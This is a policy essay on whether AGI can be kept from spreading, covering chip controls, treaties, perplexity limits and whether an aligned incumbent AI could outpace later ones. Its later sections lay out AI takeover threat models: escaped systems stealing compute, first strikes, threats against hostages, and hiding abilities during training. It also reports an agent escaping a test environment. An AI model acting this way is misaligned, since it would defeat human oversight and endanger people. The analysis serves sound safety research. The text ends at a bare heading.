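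Iran is a member of the NPT and had enriched uranium well beyond what power stations need. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it on 28 February 2026. Bombing can destroy centrifuges but is much less likely to destroy the knowledge of how to build them. Other governments may conclude that stopping just short of a bomb is more dangerous than having one, since nobody has tried to disarm North Korea by force. But a government considering a programme now has more reason to fear an attack before it finishes.

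### How AGI differs

AI chips resemble fissile material in that only a few very complex factories can make the most advanced ones, which makes them easier to control. A government that could not find every AI researcher might still be able to limit the supply of chips, and current chip controls rely on this.

But a given stock of chips can do more each year as software improves, whereas a kilogram of plutonium cannot become several times as useful every year. Even if the fivefold fall in cost that McNamara feared had come within ten years, a bomb would have become only about 15% cheaper each year. In the earlier illustration of AI costs, the price of a fixed capability falls by 76% a year, making it 1.7 million times lower after ten years. This is a strong reason to expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear weapons, because a limit on chips that stops a builder today may not stop them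 a few years later.

Chips also have far more civilian uses than fissile material, so restricting them does more economic damage and meets more resistance. The evidence is mixed on whether civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. *Spreading Temptation*, based on more than 2,000 agreements between countries, concludes that civilian nuclear help makes recipients more likely to seek weapons and eventually get them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that such programmes create political obstacles to building a bomb. For example, a country that depends on foreign fuel could lose its supply if it pursued weapons. A country that depends on foreign chips might be cautious for the same reason. But nuclear inspectors can measure whether fuel is missing, whereas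 training a dangerous model uses up no chips, so counting them would not reveal it.

A test explosion reveals that a country has built a bomb, and sometimes how. China's first test surprised American intelligence because it used enriched uranium rather than plutonium. An AGI could pass its first tests inside an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing, which would make it harder to enforce an agreement or respond in time. This difference is limited, since South Africa never tested its bombs and the Livermore physicists thought their design would work without a test. Secrecy might also slow the spread a little, because China's test put pressure on India to follow, and a hidden AGI would not put the same pressure on rivals.

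AGI is harder to contain than the bomb because it can be copied. Stealing a bomb yields only one weapon, and a stolen design is not enough to build one without fissile material. With stolen weights, a network like Khan's could sell the finished system repeatedly, and a customer like Libya would need only enough computing power to run it.

AGI could also earn its owner a profit, whereas nuclear weapons are an expense. The CIA estimated that France's nuclear force took up 15–20% of its defence effort in the early 1960s and might take up 40–60% by the end of the decade. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons saved money and lost little that their voters would miss. Giving up AGI could mean giving up enormous wealth, and companies as well as governments would want to build it. On balance, the prospect of profit greatly strengthens the motive to build AGI, although it also gives outsiders some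 influence over companies. This may be the most important difference between AGI and nuclear weapons, since weak motives explain much of the restraint over nuclear weapons.

The world has also survived some failures of nuclear control. Six countries built the bomb after Kennedy's warning, and none of them has used it in war. If each AGI builder had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration, six more builders would together have about a 26% chance of causing one. A control regime as successful as the nuclear one could therefore still allow too many AGI builders.

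Alliances are a more encouraging precedent. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because those of the United States protected them. Similarly, the first owner of an aligned AGI could offer other countries protection and a share of the system's benefits if they agreed not to build their own. But they would have to trust the owner not to withdraw the offer or turn the system against them, and France built its own bomb partly because it did not want to depend on the United States.

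## Whether chip controls and treaties can hold as training gets cheaper

Governments that want to limit who can build powerful AI usually start with chips, because chips are much easier to find and count than researchers or ideas. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. A developer also needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its top speed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 26,000 H100s for three months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 35 megawatts, enough to power a town.

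Export licensing lets a government refuse a sale before the chips leave the country. Reporting thresholds require developers to tell the authorities about any training run above a certain number of operations. President Biden set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to identify models that need extra precautions.

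Regulators could also track chips after the sale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses location verification, or checking where a chip physically is, which American policymakers increasingly favour as a way to detect smuggling. Inspectors could visit data centres and check whether the chips there are training a new model or running an existing one. Governments could also forbid certain kinds of research, which is the only one of these tools that acts directly on software. A treaty could apply any of these tools in many countries at once.

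### How long a threshold lasts

A limit on training compute loses force as algorithms and data improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, the time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C* is

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*)/ln(*a*).

If the number of operations needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ today will need 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years (ln(100)/ln(3)). Cheaper chips don't change this figure, because the limit counts operations rather than dollars, but they let more people afford the run. The table ignores falling chip prices and assumes every run costs $3 per H100 per hour, the rate in Karpathy's GPT-2 contest.

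| Time | Operations needed | H100s for three months | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 26,000 | $170 million |
| After 4.2 years | 10²⁴ | 260 | $1.7 million |
| After 8.4 years | 10²² | 3 | $17,000 |

The threefold rate appears in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings. The next table uses several of the rates researchers have estimated to show how soon a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴, and how soon 16 H100s could train it in three months.

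| Yearly gain (*a*) | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The slowest rate comes from experiments on small models. The fastest is Aaron Scher's own forecast for developers who are catching up, and it would leave the authorities under his draft treaty much less time than the rate in the draft. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. Another such jump could make a threshold ineffective before regulators noticed.

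A regulator could respond by lowering the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could do so as algorithms improved. But each reduction would subject smaller organisations to the rules. A limit of 10²⁶ would affect a few very large companies, 10²⁴ would affect start-ups and university laboratories, and 10²² would affect anyone able to rent three chips. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if the trend continues. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think doing so would be wrong.

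The alternative is to regulate only developers near the frontier and let the compute limit rise with the largest training runs. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and it makes sense if the newest models are always the most dangerous. Pilz and colleagues think oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because dangerous abilities will probably appear in their models first. They also report that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ would reach about 3 × 10²⁸ in 4.2 years, by which time 10²⁴ would be enough to build the system that originally worried regulators. Such a limit gives governments early warning of a danger but does not cover the later builders the proliferation argument is about.

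Developers can also spread one training run over several sites that exchange results through a network, a method called distributed training. Slow connections waste some of the chips' time. Even without that waste, a secret builder with 16 H100s at each site would need about 1,600 sites to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and it is hard to see how anyone could hide so many. The same builder would need only 17 sites for 10²⁴ operations.

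The chips already sold are a further problem. A correction Epoch AI published in April 2026 implies a world stock equal to about 20 million H100s, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 1/800 of it. Scher and colleagues want governments to search for existing chips as well as monitor new ones. Older chips will make up a shrinking share of the total, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share.

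### What export controls had achieved by late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

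Less direct evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the difference would pay for about another 100,000 H100s.

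Smuggling on this scale would ruin a ban on large training runs, since 660,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of 10²⁶ operations each in three months. A policy meant to keep China behind may still work, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips without the controls.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which the export rules did not clearly forbid. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

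The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which partly deals with distributed training. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

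The limit is 12 million units of a processing measure on which an H100 scores about 15,800, or roughly 760 H100s. In three months, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same chips could do in 2031 what takes about 76,000 H100s now. Companies that cannot rent the chips to train a model can still download one. The rule also removes an export-control category for model weights, which BIS created in January 2025 but said four months later that it would not enforce.

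American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow sales of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of how many H100-equivalents smugglers had delivered.

Some signs suggest that tighter controls slow Chinese developers down. By early November Nvidia was itself restricting overseas rentals, and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of its newer B300 chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, who said the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow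 from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Z.ai has delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One source said that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027.

These forecasts come from unnamed people, some of whom may want the restrictions to look effective or harmful. Even if they are right, the effect is modest. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months behind the frontier, and the lag grows until the next release. The average lag would be about five months if Moonshot released a model every six months, and about eight if it released one every year, or more if each new model also came out further behind.

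Chinese developers have also adapted. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, Z.ai claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot came close to the frontier either by using banned chips despite the controls or by managing without them, and both possibilities are bad news for anyone relying on controls to stop the spread.

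### Agreements to halt or limit development

MIRI's draft treaty would limit both hardware and software. Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky in "AGI Ruin", expect AI to keep improving through whichever is left unrestricted. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

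Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1 took more operations than the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid training new models at the scale of some already in use, although existing models could keep running. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored buildings. The 16 H100s that the treaty allows elsewhere would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone secretly breaking the rule would have to link several hidden sites or deceive the inspectors.

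The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Intelligence agencies would watch for such work, and officials would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of secret research. The coalition would impose export controls and sanctions on countries outside it, and would ultimately act to disrupt their projects, which raises the same difficulties as sabotage.

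The treaty would let factories keep making chips under supervision, so it wouldn't stop hardware completely, and it may not need to stop software progress completely either. If the research limits cut the yearly gain in software efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the operations needed for training would take 25 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of 4.2. Yudkowsky's requirement that progress stop "completely" is too strong if a delay of a few decades would be enough.

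Much therefore depends on the research limits, which are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number may soon matter less, because AI agents have begun to find improvements themselves, including some record-setting ones in the NanoGPT speedrun. Officials could interview researchers about their work but could not do the same with an agent running on somebody's 16 unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could also fail if a different approach to AI needed little computing power.

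They also accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

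In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a less ambitious form of nonproliferation, meant mainly to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from obtaining AI they could use as a weapon. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track fissile material, companies would protect their model weights from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. These measures would not halt research or limit what the United States and China themselves build. By Yudkowsky's test they would only delay the spread, since smaller and smaller numbers of chips would be worth tracking. They would still help against misuse by groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

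On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits are meant to preserve human control while AI development continues. They could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. They cite OpenAI, which in September paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to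 a company that broke the rules.

They suggest perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shortly before. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower score is better. Unlike a limit on computing operations, a perplexity limit stays effective when someone finds a more efficient way to train, because the resulting model's perplexity also falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

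Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own figures and calls this measure an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The later stage of reinforcement learning doesn't affect the measure, so a limit would encourage companies to rely more on that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much the measure can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal scores for predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods and have them ready when the limit rose.

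Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the loophole with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated that scores among models with equal perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. AGI that was three years away would then be nearly six years away. The delay would be shorter if companies put more effort into the methods the limit left free.

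Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that companies could game such a limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. They also worry that if researchers keep finding better algorithms that their companies aren't allowed to use, a thief could pass them to a rival, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up quickly. They still favour the limit, and would like it more if it also restricted research on pre-training algorithms. That would bring the proposal closer to MIRI's treaty, although it would still do nothing about developers who never joined.

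### What a delay is worth

Delaying everyone is useful if people use the time well. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would consider ending the pause once alignment research had a years-long record of success, governments had strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to proceed.

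In the earlier example, twenty independent builders each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each year of delay lets researchers reduce that chance by a tenth of its current value. The combined risk then depends on both the length of the delay and the number of builders when it ends.

| Delay | Builders afterwards | Risk per builder | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
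| None | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 6 months | 20 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 5 years | 20 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 20 years | 20 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 5 years | 40 | 3.0% | 70% |

At this rate, a six-month delay hardly matters. A five-year delay helps a good deal if the number of builders stays the same, but makes things worse if cheaper training doubles that number in the meantime. This is the best reason to take Yudkowsky's point about software seriously. A pause that holds back the leaders while algorithms keep improving could end with more builders than there would have been without it.

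The value of a delay also depends on whether alignment research can continue without stronger models to study. If a five-year halt slowed this research to half speed, it would reduce the combined risk only to 55%, even with no new builders. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for stronger AI to do the research is a gamble, since early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly or may not be trying to help. They concede that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial uses of AI, giving up the American lead and creating openings for authoritarian governments, but they think racing to superintelligence would concentrate power more.

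Export controls hold back followers but leave the leader free to continue. They therefore add little time for alignment work before the first AGI exists, but they extend the period in which its owner has no rival. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's protection against a dangerous capability depends on how long the capability takes to spread from its first developers to irresponsible ones. Three extra months might be enough to repair some vulnerable software or negotiate with another government. They could matter far more if an early AGI could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

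## Whether an early aligned AI could keep its advantage over later unaligned ones

An unaligned AGI built after an aligned one would enter a world that already had a powerful AI. If the aligned system's owner had used the head start well, the unaligned one might never become strong enough to do irreversible harm. In that case, careless builders would still cause problems, but nobody would have to stop them in advance.

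The owner of the earlier system has had time to buy chips, earn money and win customers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leading developer can profit from economies of scale and network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) even after its models stop being the best. Where AIs compete directly, as in trading or lawsuits, a small lead in performance may also bring a disproportionate reward.

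The early aligned AI can also legally own data centres, sign contracts, hire people and call the police. An unaligned AI that has escaped from its builder has to steal computing power, or pay for it through people it has deceived, while staying hidden. Before any rival appears, the aligned AI can repair software and prepare a response. It can also use more chips and more copies of itself to design its successor.

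### Free energy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano relied on advantages like these in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin". He agrees with Yudkowsky on many points, including that powerful AI systems may well take control from humanity permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several less dramatic ways, such as consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

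"Free energy", a term borrowed from physics, here means whatever a new AI could easily exploit, such as computers with unpatched security holes, profitable work that no AI does yet, and military inventions that nobody has made yet. All of these are available to the first AGI. A later one has to compete with AIs that already do the work, and can hack fewer computers if aligned AIs have patched most of them. Its military inventions also give it less of an advantage if armies and police forces have better equipment by then.

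*The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) uses the same image more pessimistically. AI systems could easily copy themselves but currently do not, so a large store of resources lies behind a very small barrier. The first self-replicating AGI consumes much of it, and its copies then adapt to different niches and grow apart. This is also a problem for Christiano's proposal, because an aligned AI must spread widely to use up the free energy, and the more widely it spreads, the harder it is for its owner to check that every copy is still aligned.

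An aligned AI also cannot legally take some of the free energy. It can compete for paid work and repair its customers' computers, but breaking into a stranger's machine to keep a rival out is usually a crime. Theft, fraud and blackmail are crimes too, so those opportunities remain open to a later unaligned AI, which might use them to support itself after escaping.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

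Christiano (2019) had already given a more general reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He considers the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy for gaining similar influence. He requires this influence to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

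The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. The aligned AI plans as its rival would have planned, without watching or imitating it, and uses what it gains for its own goals. A majority can use a minority's strategies in this way, but the reverse isn't always possible. For example, a plan that depends on working with people who share one's values is of little use to somebody whose values are rare.

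In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry each group can expect as much influence as the AI, and people together keep 99%. The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which analyses games where players with identical options divide a fixed total. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average. The coalition splits into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each team chooses its moves at random with the same probabilities as the opponents. The opponents then do no better on average than any one team, so their average share is at most 1/*k* of the total.

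The share of the payoff that a coalition can guarantee itself rises in steps as the coalition grows. A coalition of two-thirds of the players can secure two-thirds of the total payoff, but a commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some games a coalition just short of that size can get no more than half. The majority must also know how its opponents choose their moves, and Taylor concedes that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than a large one would to spy on it. She adds that the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. For instance, a famous company has no obvious equivalent to a fugitive's plan for staying hidden.

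Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who expects developers to deal with misalignment as they go, commented on Christiano's post. He agreed that people who had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least that share. He was less sure how the world would reach that situation, since he mostly worried about people failing to solve alignment and deploying the systems anyway. He could see it happening through a gradual transition in which people had mostly solved alignment, but somebody still built an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice. This closely resembles the situation in the proliferation argument, where the first builder succeeds at alignment and a later one fails.

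### How long a lead lasts

Even a large majority could shrink if the newcomer grew faster. Suppose that an incumbent starts with *R* times the newcomer's resources and that both grow exponentially, but the newcomer's growth rate is higher by *d* per year. After *t* years the ratio between them has fallen to *R* × e^(−*dt*), so the newcomer draws level after

*t* = ln(*R*)/*d* years.

These are continuous growth rates, so a *d* of 0.5 means the newcomer grows by an extra factor of about 1.6 each year, and a *d* of 5 means an extra factor of about 150. With *R* at 100, the incumbent stays ahead for about nine years in the first case and eleven months in the second.

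If an AI's effective resources (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grow tenfold a year, it has 10^*L* times the resources of an AI *L* years behind it. A lead of four months, the average lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index, would then give it only about twice the resources.

| Head start | Ratio (*R*) | Time until overtaken, *d* = 0.5 | Time until overtaken, *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
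| 4 months | 2.2 | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| 1 year | 10 | 4.6 years | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 100 | 9.2 years | 11 months |
| 4 years | 10,000 | 18 years | 22 months |

If the newcomer's growth rate is higher by a fixed percentage, the length of time the lead lasts doesn't depend on the general speed of progress. A four-month lead over a newcomer whose growth rate is 10% higher lasts 40 months (four months divided by 0.1), whether both sides are growing tenfold or a thousandfold a year.

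Nobody knows what *d* would be, but it is probably highest while the newcomer is small. An escaped system that started on 16 H100s could multiply its computing power a thousandfold by taking over 16,000 of them. A second thousandfold increase would require 16 million H100s, most of the world's stock in early 2026. Using up free energy lowers *d* during this early period, so Christiano's two ideas support each other.

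Growth may also stop being exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research organisation, argues that AGI would let an economy turn its output into more labour, which produces still more output. The growth rate would then rise with size. In Forethought's model, an economy that starts at *Y*₀ reaches

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

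where *k* is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, then by the time it has grown tenfold the smaller one has grown only 1.8-fold, and the lead has widened from twofold to elevenfold. If AI systems grew like this, a newcomer would have to use each unit of its resources *R* times as productively as the incumbent just to avoid falling further behind. Under equal exponential growth, by contrast, the ratio between them would never change.

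Forethought thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It considers copying by followers the best objection to this argument, since the leader's own companies would want to sell the technology and would resist restrictions. In one example, competing American companies rent out AIs that direct workers in German factories, so the robots those workers build end up in Germany. An unaligned newcomer could also buy or steal technology from an early aligned AI. But copying alone would only let the newcomer catch up, and it would need its own discoveries to pull ahead.

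A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong objects that leaks and spying happen at a human pace. If AI made a leader's progress 100 times faster, ideas would not leak 100 times faster, and a four-month lead would equal 33 years of ordinary progress. The objection is a good one for human spies, but an unaligned AGI could do its own spying.

People also disagree about whether a short lead could be decisive if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that it could. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he found an important flaw in one of his main arguments. He explained the flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and gave an improved version of the argument.

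### The handicaps of an aligned incumbent

An aligned AI may face an alignment tax that its rival avoids. A one-off tax matters little. If it halves the incumbent's resources, so that *R* falls from 100 to 50, the newcomer catches up 1.4 years sooner when *d* is 0.5. A tax that slows growth every year is worse because it adds to *d* for as long as it lasts. But if resources grow tenfold a year, a tax of a tenth of the growth rate would by itself take 20 years to erase a hundredfold lead.

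Whether an early aligned AI can bear the alignment tax, the extra cost of keeping it aligned, depends partly on how much competition it faces. *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* argues that firms in an oligopoly can bear this tax but firms in a fully competitive market can't, because any firm that skips it will undercut the rest. On this view, defending against careless developers gets harder as AGI spreads, even if it spreads only among careful ones.

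Laws and approvals also slow the incumbent down. Police can normally act only after somebody has broken a law, and only on their own territory. A company's AI has even less authority outside its customers' systems. With *d* at 5, waiting three months for permission would reduce the incumbent's relative strength by a factor of 3.5. Governments could shorten the wait by deciding in advance what defensive systems may do, or by running those systems themselves. Obeying the law also brings the incumbent help from banks, hospitals and armies that a fugitive program would not get. But an unaligned AI that gained power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion and investment, might give the authorities no grounds to act until it was too late.

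Christiano himself lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. The most basic is unsolved alignment, because people can't benefit from an AI's planning if it doesn't work for them. In the proliferation argument, the first builder is assumed to have solved alignment, but several of the other problems would remain.

One way a later unaligned AI could offset an aligned AI's advantage is by threatening to kill people. The aligned side may have no equally effective threat to make in return, because an AI can keep backup copies of itself, while people who are killed can't be brought back. The aligned AI could refuse to bargain or try to take away the means of carrying out the threat, but if it cares about the hostages, it can't treat their deaths as minor.

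Christiano worries less about recklessness. He thinks it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident, so an AI gains little from being willing to risk extinction. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build an AI to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. Strategy-stealing doesn't help here, because the aligned side has no use for a plan that leaves nobody alive.

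People also spend some of their resources on the present, while an unaligned AI might invest everything in future power. Christiano expects this to give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai thinks even a one-time advantage could lose humanity much of the future's value. In a contest lasting only a few years, if the incumbent's owners kept spending their profits, that spending might act more like another tax on growth. Christiano is more concerned that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The incumbent can't count on human cooperation, since a newcomer with a cheaper service could win customers who didn't know it was dangerous.

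Dai mainly objects to the idea that an aligned AI could copy a superhuman strategy at all. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it accepts correction and respects what its users currently want. But a user may not recognise which resources will matter in ten years. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human can see that the program is taking better positions, but can't stop it without handing every move to an AI that plays only to win.

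Christiano answers that the user can ask the AI to gather influence that is useful for many purposes, keep the user in control of it, and ask later how to use it. This seems workable for money and computing power. It is less convincing for actions whose value the user can't judge and might forbid, and Dai wanted a much more precise account of how the AI could be both corrigible and competitive. A user who insisted on understanding every step would reduce the risk from their own AI, but would also slow it down in competition with other people's AIs.

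Strategy-stealing is weakest against a first strike. If the newcomer's best plan is to hide and then disable everyone else at once, the incumbent gains nothing by discovering the plan afterwards. In principle, the incumbent could have used the same strategy first, but disabling its rivals before they attacked would have been a pivotal act. Strategy-stealing therefore leads to Yudkowsky's conclusion in cases where striking first decides the outcome.

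A newcomer might also make a single invention that outweighs all the incumbent's resources. In the comments on Christiano's reply, one reader expects dangerous AGI to come from a different line of research than today's language models, one that works more like a brain. The reader thinks this approach could eventually need only modest amounts of chips and money. In the reader's view, it could produce a world-destroying system perhaps two years after it comes to dominate the field, or perhaps immediately.

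Christiano expects more warning because he thinks AIs will get better at improving themselves gradually, and that any system able to build decisive new weapons will come after others that could do nearly as much. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities throughout training, because developers constantly reward impressive results.

Whether a newcomer could overtake the incumbent with a private improvement also depends on the size of the lead. An improvement that matched the Transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving in compute would overcome a four-month lead worth a factor of 2.2, but would leave the newcomer behind by a factor of 14 if the lead were hundredfold. Closing the hundredfold lead with a single invention would take a saving equal to a bit more than two Transformer-sized improvements combined.

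### When a head start would be enough

The overtaking formula is too generous to the incumbent in one respect, because a newcomer may not have to overtake anyone to cause a catastrophe. If it becomes dangerous once it has 1/*q* of the incumbent's resources, the incumbent has only

*t* = ln(*R*/*q*)/*d* years

to find and contain it. With *R* at 10,000 and *q* at 100, that is nine years when *d* is 0.5 and eleven months when *d* is 5, half the times in the table. With *R* at 100, the newcomer is dangerous from its first day.

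A head start could therefore make it unnecessary to shut down any developer if the lead was worth years of progress, or if growth fed on itself so that a shorter lead widened. Together, the aligned systems would need to hold a large majority of the world's computing power when the first unaligned AGI appeared. Their owners would have to reinvest and cooperate enough to grow almost as fast as the unaligned one. They would also need legal authority to act against a system that started breaking into computers or threatening people. Governments would find such action much easier to justify than raiding a company that had not yet harmed anyone.

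The hardest condition to meet is that *q* stays small, so that a system with a tiny share of the world's resources can't do irreversible damage. The incumbent must prevent such damage by every newcomer, and even a small chance of failure each time adds up. The chance per newcomer might fall as the incumbent grew richer and filled more of the gaps, especially for attacks that depend on stealing money or computing power. It would fall much less for attacks with a weapon, such as an engineered germ, that works almost as well against a rich victim as a poor one.

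## Whether defences could make the spread of AGI tolerable

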